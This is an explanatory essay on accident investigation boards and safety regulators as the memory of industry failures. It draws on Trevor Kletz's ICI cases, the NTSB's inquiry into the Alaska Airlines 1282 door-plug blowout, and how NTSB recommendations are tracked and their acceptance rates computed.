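# Accident Investigation Boards and Regulators as the Memory of Industry Failures

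## What it means for an outside body to remember for an industry

Accident investigation boards, safety regulators and confidential reporting systems collect knowledge of an industry's failures and keep it outside the companies where the failures happened. Governments run boards and regulators for industries including aviation, railways, shipping, pipelines and chemical plants. One argument for having them is that companies forget. The best-known version comes from Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who advised Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British manufacturer, on safety from 1968 until he retired in 1982. It appears at the head of the *Lessons Learned Database*, the Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) accident library: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz (1993) concluded that companies therefore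 keep having the same kinds of accidents.

Kletz took his evidence largely from ICI's own files. *Some Accidents Which Have Recurred After Ten or More Years* (Kletz, 1976), an issue of the monthly safety newsletter he wrote for the company, compared old accidents with later ones that resembled them. In 1928, workmen at the Billingham factory were modifying a gas main three feet across when gas leaked through a closed valve. One of them struck a match to see what he was doing, and the explosion killed a man. The report ended by warning never to rely on a valve alone and to use a slip-plate, a solid plate inserted in a joint to block the pipe. In 1967, a fitter took the cover off a large pump whose suction valve someone had left open, and hot oil came out and caught fire. Nobody had fitted slip-plates, because it was not the custom. The practice had lapsed at some point in the intervening 39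 years, "no-one knows when or why", and everyone had forgotten the 1928 report until Kletz came across it.

Kletz was looking for accidents that had recurred, so a lesson that ICI had remembered for fifty years would not have appeared in his newsletter. He warned readers in the same issue that people can falsify history by selection as well as by deceit. The pairs of accidents show that a large and technically capable company can forget a lesson completely, but not how often this happens.

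### How a company loses a lesson

The most common explanation for why companies forget is that people leave. *The Management of Organisational Change* (Kletz, 2003) describes the start-up of an ethylene plant at which a column overflowed unnoticed for hours, until the flare stack failed and a fire followed. About seven years earlier, in a recession, the company had cut staff at every level, and many experienced people had left or retired early. Few of those who remained knew how important it was to leave the control room and look round when there were problems. If they had looked, they would have seen ice on the column. Barry Throness tested employees of his own company on incidents in its safety database and, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *How to Communicate Accidents*, found that corporate memory lasted only three years. He tested only one company, and interviews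 may understate what a company retains, since a procedure may preserve what the person following it has forgotten.

*Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), published by the European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA), disputes Kletz's famous sentence in a footnote, arguing that operating procedures and design rules also hold the lessons of past accidents. One of Kletz's own cases supports the objection but also shows its limit. After a propylene fire badly burned four men in 1956, ICI spent £300,000 on changes that included moving the pumps into an open-sided building, where the wind would disperse small leaks. Designers followed the recommendation on new plants for twelve years. Then, in 1968, they drew up an almost fully enclosed compressor house to keep noise out of a neighbouring workshop. They still had the design rule but had lost the reason for it,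 which made the rule easy to set aside. Kletz proposed adding a note to every standard to explain why the company had adopted it.

Written records can fail as well. In 1948 a chargehand (junior foreman) at ICI died when a blockage in a sampling line cleared suddenly and the vent pipe swung round and hit him. In 1968 a blocked vent caused a tank to burst and killed two men 200 yards from the first accident, in an area under different management. Nobody involved in the second accident had heard of the first. A report on the 1948 death existed, but finding it took an old hand's vague recollection and a long search.

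Changes of ownership do more damage. ESReDA points out that the seller of a plant may not pass on the design records, in which case the buyer doesn't know why it was built and maintained the way it was. Outsourcing moves knowledge to contractors, who take it with them when they leave. Kletz (2008) recorded in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years* that his successor kept the newsletter going for eighteen months and that ICI abandoned it when he too retired early. By 2008 the company had closed or sold every plant it owned in 1982 except its paint factories.

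Fear of lawsuits can stop a company from recording an accident or sharing the record. The company with the ethylene plant had an outstanding reputation for openness, yet no report of the fire appeared outside the local newspaper for about twelve years, by which time the company had sold the plant. Kletz gave no reason for the silence, but liability is a plausible one in cases like this. In the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, the committee that proposed an American accident board for chemicals argued that companies would not cooperate fully if claimants could use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages. The committee had outside investigators in mind, but a company lawyer can apply the same reasoning to an internal memo, since a frank analysis of causes that helps the next shift could also help claimants in court.

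### External memory and five tests of it

External memory here means knowledge of past failures that someone keeps outside the company where they happened and that others can consult. It is useful only if a person who faces the same hazard years later can find the lesson and acts on it. Kletz's newsletters became external memory almost by accident. He sent copies to other companies, universities and the British safety regulator, about 2,500 in all by the mid-1970s, and IChemE later put all 171 issues on the internet. An engineer with no connection to ICI can now search them for a type of valve.

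Five questions serve to judge any such memory, whether a company or an outside body holds it:

- Is the lesson captured? Someone has to find out why the failure happened and write it down. When an ICI operator opened a pressure filter too early in 1965 and the door crushed him, the company did not fully recognise that the design of the job had made such a death almost inevitable, and it changed less than it might have. In 1974 a driver died opening a tanker that was still under pressure.
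- Is it kept? The record has to outlast retirements, reorganisations and the sale of the plant.
- Is it findable? The 1928 report was in the files for decades and was of no use to the fitter in 1967.
- Is it acted on? Somebody has to change a machine, a procedure or a rule, and the change has to last. ICI publicised the lessons of a fatal ethylene explosion in 1969 widely. Another explosion followed in 1971, in an unventilated hydrogen compressor house, because people believed that hydrogen behaved differently.
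- Is it safe from deletion? Neglect is one danger to a record and a deliberate decision is another. An owner can shut a newsletter, and a government can shut a board: CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* passes on a presidential proposal to give the American chemical accident board no money at all.

### Investigators, regulators and reporting systems

An investigation board is a public body that finds out why accidents happened and recommends changes, without power to make rules or punish. The United States has one for transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and one for chemical plants, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Boards are strongest at establishing cause. The Senate committee wanted CSB investigators to be able to inspect the site, take samples and subpoena witnesses, and to pursue every circumstance that contributed to an accident, whether or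 not anyone had broken a rule. Boards finish with a statement of probable cause, a formal finding of why the accident happened, which does not decide who is liable. They then have to persuade others to adopt their recommendations, because they cannot force anyone to do so. In 1998 a burning propane tank exploded on an Iowa turkey farm and killed two volunteer firefighters, who had believed they were safe as long as they avoided the two ends of the tank. Poje and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Role of the Chemical Safety Board in Preventing Chemical Accidents*, report that the CSB, of which both were members, asked the two organisations behind the firefighters' training to change their courses, and that both did. The Department of Transportation also corrected its emergency guidebook, which had advised crews to stay away from the ends of tanks.

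A regulator is a public body that can make binding rules and enforce them, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for American aircraft, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for American chemical plants. Once a regulator has made a lesson into a rule, companies that never heard of the accident have to obey it. Regulators are less good at discovering that their own rules were inadequate. The Senate committee observed that agencies that both regulate and investigate tend to blame accidents on breaches of existing rules and to neglect causes for which they can take no enforcement action. *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created*, from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that had pressed for the CSB, similarly describes EPA and OSHA as having a disincentive to identify certain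 kinds of problem.

Confidential reporting systems collect accounts from the people involved and withhold their identities. Many of these accounts concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and that leave no wreckage to prompt an investigation. Kletz did something similar. Colleagues and other companies let him describe accidents and near misses that reflected badly on them because he never printed where they had occurred, and when anyone asked, he apologised for his poor memory. Confidential reports need not be anonymous, and ESReDA notes that many successful systems let staff contact the reporter when they need to understand an event better. Staff cannot order remedies or make anyone report, however, so a rise in reports may reflect either more danger or more trust in the system.

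### Why the United States separated investigators from regulators

American aviation did not separate rule-making from accident investigation at first. In 1926 Congress assigned the Department of Commerce to investigate air accidents, and in 1940 the work passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which the Senate committee later credited with firmly separating the two functions. The NTSB began on April 1, 1967, as part of the new Department of Transportation. AINonline's *NTSB Marks 50th Anniversary* (2017) describes the early board as quasi-independent, led by five presidential appointees, with a first staff of 185 from the Civil Aeronautics Board.

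The arrangement had a weakness, since the department that housed the investigators also had charge of the FAA, whose work they had to examine. Congress took the board out of the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect on April 1, 1975, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*. Congress reasoned that no agency could do the job properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of every other agency. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* adds that the department's own decisions affect safety, so an accident may expose a fault in them. In January 2024, for example, a Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, in flight near Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. It also named the FAA's ineffective enforcement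 and audit planning as a contributing factor, a finding that a board inside the FAA's own department would have had more reason to soften.

The chemical industry got its own board later than transport, which was as far as the NTSB's remit extended. Firehouse's *Chemical Safety Board Goes To Work* recounts that when a propane rail car exploded at Kingman, Arizona, killing eleven firefighters and a civilian, NTSB staff went to the scene but could not investigate because the tank was on a siding and not in transit. The 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and a run of American accidents in 1987–1989 led Congress to create a chemical board, modeled on the NTSB, in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

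The committee wanted the board to be independent because it doubted that a rule-making agency would readily admit that its rules had been insufficient, and because it expected EPA to make little use of its new powers over accident prevention without outside pressure. The board would apply that pressure by sending EPA proposals for rules, which the head of the agency would have to answer formally and in public. An earlier version of the bill had let the heads of EPA and the Labor Department choose four of the five members. The committee gave every appointment to the President, subject to Senate confirmation, and barred other officials from reviewing the board's reports before publication. To protect cooperation, Congress also kept the board's conclusions out of damages suits. Congress did not fund the board until 1998, according to the CSB, and work began that January, more than seven years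 after the law passed.

### Keeping the record and running the plant

This evidence does not settle whether outside bodies do better than the companies they watch. They are probably better at keeping records, because a public board does not get sold, publishes what it finds, and has no product to defend. But its staff do not run the plant or the airline. When the managers of ICI's newly enclosed compressor house received the report on the 1969 ethylene explosion, they had the walls pulled down at once. No investigation board has the power to do that, and even a regulator has to draft a rule and then check whether companies follow it.

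Kletz's later experience also suggests that a good archive is not enough. In 2008, after his newsletters had circulated far beyond ICI for decades, he wrote that most of the accidents in them were still recurring. IChemE quotes his view that the failure lies in not using the knowledge that people already have. But nobody had to reply to a newsletter, and a regulator's rule or a board's public recommendation might have done more.

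The comparison is also hard to make fairly because the two kinds of forgetting are not equally visible. Anyone can look up a board's recommendation and see that the recipient ignored it. A company's lapse usually comes to light only when the accident happens again and somebody searches the files, while the lessons that companies keep, in a valve specification or a supervisor's habit, never come to light. Counting surviving reports would favour the outside bodies, so a fair comparison would look at how equipment and working practices changed and how long those changes lasted.

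## How an accident becomes a public record

The NTSB completed every stage of its procedure for Alaska Airlines flight 1282, the Boeing 737-9 that lost a door plug near Portland, between January 2024 and June 2025. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the other 169 people on board were unhurt. The accident began with a factory job that Boeing had no record of, and most of what the public knows about that job comes from the investigation.

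### Notification and launch

Airlines must tell the NTSB about accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a landing on the wrong runway. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the board then decides whether to investigate, gathers facts, analyzes them, adopts a final report and campaigns for its recommendations. These stages overlap; for example, investigators may study the weather while they wait for an aircraft's logbooks. The board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. If a disaster turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the local police take over.

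Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but the board investigates only selected road crashes. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents by September 2025, and thousands of surface accidents. The public record therefore covers nearly all aircraft accidents but only a sample of road crashes.

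NTSB investigators take turns on call for the Go Team, which travels to the scene of a major accident. An investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each of the other specialists handles one part of the inquiry, such as the airframe, the engines, the weather, air traffic control or the crew's fatigue and training. A board member travels with them to speak to the press. NTSB (2024), its guidance for companies, describes a command post near the site, usually in a hotel, and an opening meeting at which the board sets up the working groups. The groups report progress every evening, and the board bars journalists, lawyers and company press officers from those meetings.

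### Wreckage and recorders

The door plug that blew out was found in a Portland neighborhood two days after the flight, according to NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Twelve stops on the door frame keep such a plug from moving outward, and four bolts keep it from sliding up past the stops. Nobody found the bolts, so the board's materials laboratory had to work out from the metal whether they had broken or had never been there.

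The full account is in NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Scrapes on the stops showed that the plug had moved up and then out. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore loose, which meant the bolts were already missing. Faint rings around some of the holes showed where washers had once pressed, so bolts had been installed there and later removed. Parallel lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near the seal indicated that the plug had crept upward over earlier flights.

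When investigators took the bolts out of the plug on the other side of the airplane and pulled, it barely moved. Lifting it took two people and more than 150 pounds of force, so the board had to explain how the missing plug had moved upward. Boeing's engineers used data from the airplane's last nine flights to estimate that vibration had reduced the missing plug's effective weight from 63 pounds to about 25 at one moment. The board concluded that the shaking and flexing of ordinary flight had probably worked the plug upward a little at a time over the airplane's 154 flights.

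Specialists at headquarters in Washington read the recorders. The flight data survived, but the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound and kept recording over itself after the landing. Alaska's manual told crews to cut the recorder's power as soon as possible after an accident. The crew didn't, and the audio of the accident was gone by the time maintenance staff did. As a result, the board could not establish why the captain and a flight attendant had failed to reach each other on the interphone. The board lists more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that lost audio to overwriting. Congress ordered 25-hour recorders in 2024 but gave airlines six years to refit older aircraft.

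### The party system

Boeing's engineers took part because the company was a party to the investigation, an outside organization that the board brings in for its technical knowledge. NTSB's *The Party System* (2025) sets out the rules. The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the rest. In an airline accident it generally picks the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the makers of the airframe and engines. Their experts join working groups under an NTSB investigator, and they may not be lawyers or work on litigation. They check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. A party may propose its own findings of cause, which the board places in the public docket, the open file of evidence on the accident, so readers can compare a company's proposed findings with the board's.

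The board relies on parties because it is small. *NTSB Investigations and the Party Process* (Suffern and Birch, 2019) puts its staff at about 400, including roughly 90 aviation investigators. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, one major accident can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties. In an older description of its work, NTSB acknowledged that much of the background technical information in its factual reports came through the parties.

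The companies that know the most about a failure often have the most to lose from the findings. On June 25, 2024, Boeing's senior vice president of quality told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare airplanes to leave the factory. Parties to an investigation may not release information from it without the board's approval, and two days later the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the evidence investigators were still gathering. Boeing's claim also went further than the evidence, since no interview had identified who closed the plug.

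The penalty stopped Boeing from following the inquiry, but the board relied on the company for production records, employees' messages and an engineering review, which found that either of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug in place. The board still traced the accident to Boeing's own failures. But a government laboratory can tell from a bolt hole that the bolt was missing. Boeing's cooperation would matter more in a dispute over whether a design was sound, because the manufacturer may hold most of the models and test data. The Alaska case is therefore weak evidence about how the party system would perform in such a dispute.

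### What Boeing's files left out

Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that builds 737 fuselages, installed the plug and its four bolts in Kansas. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on August 31, 2023. The next day Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and Spirit had to replace them. On September 6 a Spirit contract mechanic recorded that he had done so, but a Boeing inspector found the old rivets still in place under new paint. Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the airplane with another one.

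Workers had to open the plug to replace the rivets properly. Boeing required a removal record for this work, listing the parts to put back and the inspections needed afterward. On September 17, someone wrote in the factory's message system that any removal would need this record first. The plug was opened the next morning, and investigators found no sign that anyone had created the record.

The board reconstructed the job from emails, text messages, photographs, timecards and badge logs. The plug was open by 11 a.m. on September 18 and still open at 5:09 p.m. the next day. At about 6:39 that evening, Boeing employees discussing the cabin interior exchanged a photograph that showed the plug shut and the three visible bolt positions empty. On September 20 an inspector gave the final signature for work on that part of the fuselage. She checked that the recorded steps were complete without looking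 at the airplane, and by then wall panels covered the plug. Security video might have shown who opened and closed it, but Boeing kept the video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months later.

Workers had followed the procedure before, and Boeing had paperwork for 62 earlier occasions when they opened or removed a door plug during production. But the procedure depended on someone knowing to start a record. The instruction ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases that did not need a record than cases that did. One of the 24 members of the door team, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, believed he was the only person proficient in every type, and he was on leave on both days. Boeing did not document on-the-job training, so it had no list of who had learned to open a plug. The head of the 737 program said that about half the workforce had more than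 ten years' experience a decade earlier, compared with 25 or 30 percent now. This fits Kletz's view that a company loses knowledge when its people leave.

The investigation also brought together facts that Boeing and the FAA already had. Boeing had substantively revised its removal instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction had also been involved in 16 regulatory compliance matters since 2018, of which Boeing had disclosed nine and the FAA had raised seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but workers kept removing parts without the paperwork. One of the 19 new recommendations in NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* is that the FAA keep its surveillance and audit records for longer than five years and let inspectors use them. The FAA's records probably didn't go back far enough for its inspectors to notice a problem that had lasted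 ten years.

### Testimony and legal protection

The board may hold a public hearing to fill gaps in the evidence. Witnesses testify under oath, and the NTSB can subpoena anyone who refuses to come. Only its staff, its members and the parties may ask questions, and they may not ask about fault or legal liability. At the hearing on the Alaska accident in August 2024, Boeing's senior vice president of quality again said she believed the move crew had pushed the plug shut. After questions about the timeline, she agreed the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

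The ban on questions about liability is one of several rules meant to encourage people to talk. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, as it does the chemical board's conclusions. It also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, which could otherwise be broadcast on the news, although the board publishes the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and rules out assigning blame.

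These rules did not produce a full account at Renton. Investigators collected statements from dozens of Boeing and Spirit staff and interviewed 17 Boeing production workers. None of them said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, or why no removal record existed. Some may not have known, and the door manager, who was on medical leave during the interviews, said in a written statement that he did not remember. Others may have feared for their jobs, since keeping a report out of a damages suit does not stop an employer from dismissing a mechanic who forgot the bolts. That may be why investigators learned more from the photographs and badge logs than from the interviews. The board could establish what had happened, and when to within a couple of hours, without learning who had done it, and its recommendations did not depend on a name.

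### The vote and the database

After the analysis, a draft report goes either to the board members at a public meeting or to the head of the relevant office, who can approve it on the board's behalf. The members considered the Alaska report at a public meeting on June 24, 2025, a little under 18 months after the accident. Parties and victims' relatives may not speak to the members at such meetings. The board adopted the finding that the four bolts were missing before Boeing delivered the airplane. It made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing, and repeated five older ones.

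Anyone can look up the NTSB's recommendations in CAROL (Case Analysis and Reporting Online), the board's search tool. Each recommendation has a number, so A-25-21 is the 21st aviation recommendation adopted in 2025. Its entry includes the letters between the board and the recipient, which show whether the recipient acted on it. The NTSB had counted 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients by September 2025.

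NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* shows the limits of CAROL. The tool includes every recommendation, but its investigation records begin in 1983 for aviation and 2010 for everything else. The field for sorting recommendations by subject does not work yet. An engineer with a problem like the one at Renton therefore has to guess the words an investigator used, though this is still much easier than searching ICI's old files was.

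### Accidents that never reach the record

The NTSB does not complete every investigation that the law requires. Its 2025 annual report has an appendix of about twenty pages listing the pipeline, railroad and transit accident investigations it did not complete. More than half of the list consists of freight-train accidents that killed nobody but caused damage above the reporting threshold. A stretched agency would sensibly drop these cases first, and the regulator still has some record of them. But nobody independent has established their causes, which matters because a minor derailment may have the same cause as a later fatal one.

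Another appendix lists investigations that have taken longer than 12 months. The Alaska case would have qualified, although it finished within the board's target of 12 to 24 months. A long investigation can be thorough, but until it ends, other companies may lack the full explanation of a failure that could happen to them. The board can issue recommendations before an investigation ends. In March 2025, it issued urgent ones about the airspace around Washington's Reagan National Airport, less than two months after a midair collision there killed 67 people.

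The NTSB's staff fell from 445 employees in fiscal year 2024 to 416 on September 30, 2025, after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, and the agency expected to lose more in 2026. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and assists with about 450 foreign ones. The board adopted 1,436 reports in 2025, 18 percent more than in 2024, but many of them relied on fieldwork from earlier years. Any damage from the departures would therefore show up later, in slower reports or more accidents that nobody investigates.

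## How safety recommendations are tracked and answered

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so it asks for an answer to each one, judges the answer and publishes both in its CAROL database. This usually takes several years. In September 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane dived into Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. A missing lock ring had let part of the tail's trim mechanism unscrew in flight. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, De Havilland Canada responded to three recommendations from 2023 by rewriting the maintenance manual so that mechanics fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. The company also warned operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble. The board closed all three recommendations on April 15, 2026.

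Besides the number and the letters, each entry gives the recommendation's text, the accident or study that prompted it, the addressee, the dates and the current status. According to NTSB's *Status Explanation*, the board writes to whoever is best able to fix the problem, public or private. The addressee field keeps the recipient's name from when the board wrote. For example, De Havilland Canada was formerly Viking Air, so a search under the present name may miss older letters.

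### The duty to reply

Only some recipients have a legal duty to answer. Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to send a formal written response. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The response must include a timetable for whatever the department agrees to do and reasons for whatever it refuses.

The NTSB asks all other recipients to reply by the same deadline, or within 30 days if it marks the recommendation urgent, and to send updates at least once a year.

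Congress changed the reporting rules in 2024. The board must now publish every recommendation and response online free of charge, but the Secretary no longer has to send Congress an annual report on the regulatory status of recommendations. The Secretary must still produce a narrower annual report on recommendations about airlines that operate under Part 121 of the FAA's regulations. It must list the recommendations that the department has accepted but not finished, or has refused in the past year, and explain any missed deadline. The report does not cover recommendations about charter flights and air tours.

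### Open and closed

The board's staff assess each reply and draft a classification, which the board members then approve. These are the main classes.

| Status | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open—Response Received | A reply has arrived but the members have not yet approved an assessment |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
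| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something different that would meet the aim |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board still hopes to persuade it |
| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the board asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the aim in another way |
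| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and further argument seems pointless, or it took too long |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that it was wrong, had already complied, or could not do what the board asked |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have removed the need |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation includes whatever the board still wants |

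The board closes a refused recommendation only after it gives up on persuading the recipient, so the recommendation can stay open for years. A success rate that counts only closed recommendations leaves out the refused ones that are still open.

### Seven refusals in 2025

The board has to explain to Congress every recommendation to the Department of Transportation (DOT) or the Coast Guard that it closes as unacceptable. There were seven in 2025, six of them to the FAA. In six of the seven cases, the recipient said it had already dealt with the problem.

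Three of the FAA's refusals concerned air tours. Operators could carry paying passengers under lighter rules by relying on exceptions for work such as aerial photography. The board wanted the FAA to define those terms tightly and put all air tours under one set of standards. The FAA preferred to keep interpreting the terms itself, and pointed to a 2024 rule that requires more operators to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. The board replied that these systems could not replace common standards.

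The board also asked for a formal handover when FAA staff change on a team overseeing a company in upheaval, such as a merger or bankruptcy, so that new staff would know the risks. The FAA considered its existing software, documents and staff communication sufficient. In a related recommendation, the board asked the FAA to alert inspectors to the dangers of such upheavals. The FAA cited a daily bulletin to its employees, but the bulletin had gone out before the recommendation and did not mention those dangers.

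The Coast Guard's refusal ended a case that began in 2012. The board wanted civilian staff to take the same tests after an accident that Coast Guard rules require for commercial crews. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests for them but not alcohol tests, and asked the board to close the recommendation as fulfilled. If recipients classified their own replies, six of the seven would probably appear as successes. But the board also has an interest, because it judges responses to its own recommendations.

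### Repeating a recommendation

When a later accident involves the same problem, the board can reiterate an old recommendation. In 2016, after a fatal crash at Akron, Ohio, the board issued Recommendation A-16-34, which asked the FAA to require flight data recorders, and monitoring of their data, on all flights under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter operators. InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University examined the board's data after the Washington collision of January 2025. Featherston, Sterman and colleagues reported in *Up in the Air* that the board had reiterated A-16-34 five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the nine who died in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

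Recorders might not have saved those 19 people, because monitoring prevents an accident only if the operator notices dangerous flying in the data and corrects it in time. But the count shows how long a problem can continue after an outside body has recorded it. Repeating a recommendation also gives the board no additional power.

### How the board arrives at 82 percent

According to NTSB's 2025 annual report, recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the agency had closed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) lists similar acceptance rates for every year from 1988 (80.5 percent) to 2008 (82.2 percent). The table does not state which recommendations each rate covers, but the rates stay within two percentage points over those 21 years, so they are probably running totals rather than single-year results.

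One year's results barely change a running total of this size. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. If all 125 had been unacceptable, the overall rate would have fallen only from 82 percent to about 81. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to whether recipients have recently become more willing to act.

The rate also leaves out open recommendations. Eighty-two percent of the 13,000 closed recommendations is about 10,660, or 68 percent of the roughly 15,700 the board has issued. The comparison is rough because the board usually counts a recommendation once when it issues it but counts closures by recipient. In 2025 it issued 131 recommendations, or 302 counted by recipient. After the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore, for instance, the board wrote to 30 bridge owners as well as to federal agencies.

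The totals for 2025 give very different rates depending on whether the refusals that remain open count as failures:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at year-end | Acceptable share of the closures shown | Acceptable share if open refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DOT agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 | 84% | 15% |
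| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 | 60% | 12% |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 | 100% | 7% |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 | 100% | 12% |

The last column understates performance, since it compares one year's successes with disagreements that built up over many years. But the highway agency's perfect score is no more informative, because that agency had more open unacceptable responses than any other. The FAA's score is lower partly because the board decided to stop arguing about six of the requests it had made. Across all recipients, the rate is 90 percent (113 of 125). The board's website, updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures for 2025, a similar rate of 88 percent, with no explanation of why the counts differ.

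Featherston and colleagues looked instead at the 1,396 aviation recommendations that had gone to the FAA since 2000, out of 1,752 in total. The board had marked nearly 25 percent of these as closed with unacceptable action or as superseded. Another 187 were still open, about a third of them with an unacceptable response, and 15 had been open for more than ten years. One dated from the 2009 ditching of an airliner in the Hudson River.

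Of the 1,396 recommendations, a quarter (349) were refused or superseded and 187 are still open. That leaves about 860, which is 62 percent of the total and 71 percent of the closed ones. Both percentages are rough ceilings, because the 860 may include some recommendations that the board reconsidered or that events overtook. Superseded recommendations matter even more. Each was replaced by a newer one covering what the board still wants, so counting the old one as a failure may count the same dispute twice or hide a later success. The analysis does not separate superseded recommendations from refusals. If half of the 349 were superseded and were excluded, the share of closed recommendations would rise to 83 percent, close to the board's own figure.

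Alternative actions also raise the rate, because the board counts them as acceptable. If recipients followed 62 of every 100 closed recommendations exactly and took alternative actions on another 20, the board would report a rate of 82 percent, while a strict critic would report 62 percent. The board's practice seems reasonable, because a recipient may know a better way to remove the hazard. Partial adoption can lower the rate. In 2006, Comair flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. After the accident, the board sent the FAA 11 recommendations, and the FAA adopted most of them. The board closed two as unacceptable because the FAA had applied the changes to airlines but not to other flights for hire.

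All of these rates leave out changes that people make before the board issues a recommendation. The board calls these changes safety actions and counted 356 in 2025. For example, after a fishing vessel hit an uncharted rock near Karluk, Alaska, the government's chart-makers added the rock to the chart, so no recommendation was necessary.

### The Most Wanted List

From 1990 the board also published a Most Wanted List of safety improvements. The list originally gave specific recommendations and later gave broad issues, such as fatigue or occupant protection. It could prompt a response from a whole department. DOT's report on the 2016 list, for example, described what its agencies were doing about each issue.

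The board retired the list at the end of 2023. NTSB (2023) credited it with helping to bring about automatic train control, safer fuel tanks, booster-seat laws and laws against drunken boating. It is hard to tell how much the list contributed, because the board chose issues partly by judging whether the time was right for change, so issues already close to success may have been more likely to be listed.

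Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said the board could campaign more nimbly without a formal list, which had been most useful before social media. In 2025 the staff held 62 meetings with recipients and other interested groups and made 138 follow-up calls and emails. The board's website now features a few successful recommendations each month. That may encourage recipients who want good publicity, but it puts less pressure on those who have refused.

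### Fifty recommendations after the Washington collision

An Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025. That March, the board issued two urgent recommendations about the inadequate separation between a helicopter route and one of the airport's runways, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The full investigation ended in January 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

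The most disputed recommendation concerned Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In receives the positions of others and can display them to the pilots. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but does not require ADS-B In, which the board has recommended since 2008. In a simulation that NTSB (2026) described, a system using ADS-B In would have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The crew would have learned of traffic ahead and below them, three miles away at the first alert. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, although it was only on a training flight.

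Congress can turn a recommendation into a legal requirement when the FAA does not act. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In for commercial and military flights in busy airspace. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports that the Pentagon withdrew its support because of the demands the bill placed on military aircraft. In February 2026 the House voted on the bill under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, as Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères* explains, and the bill fell one vote short.

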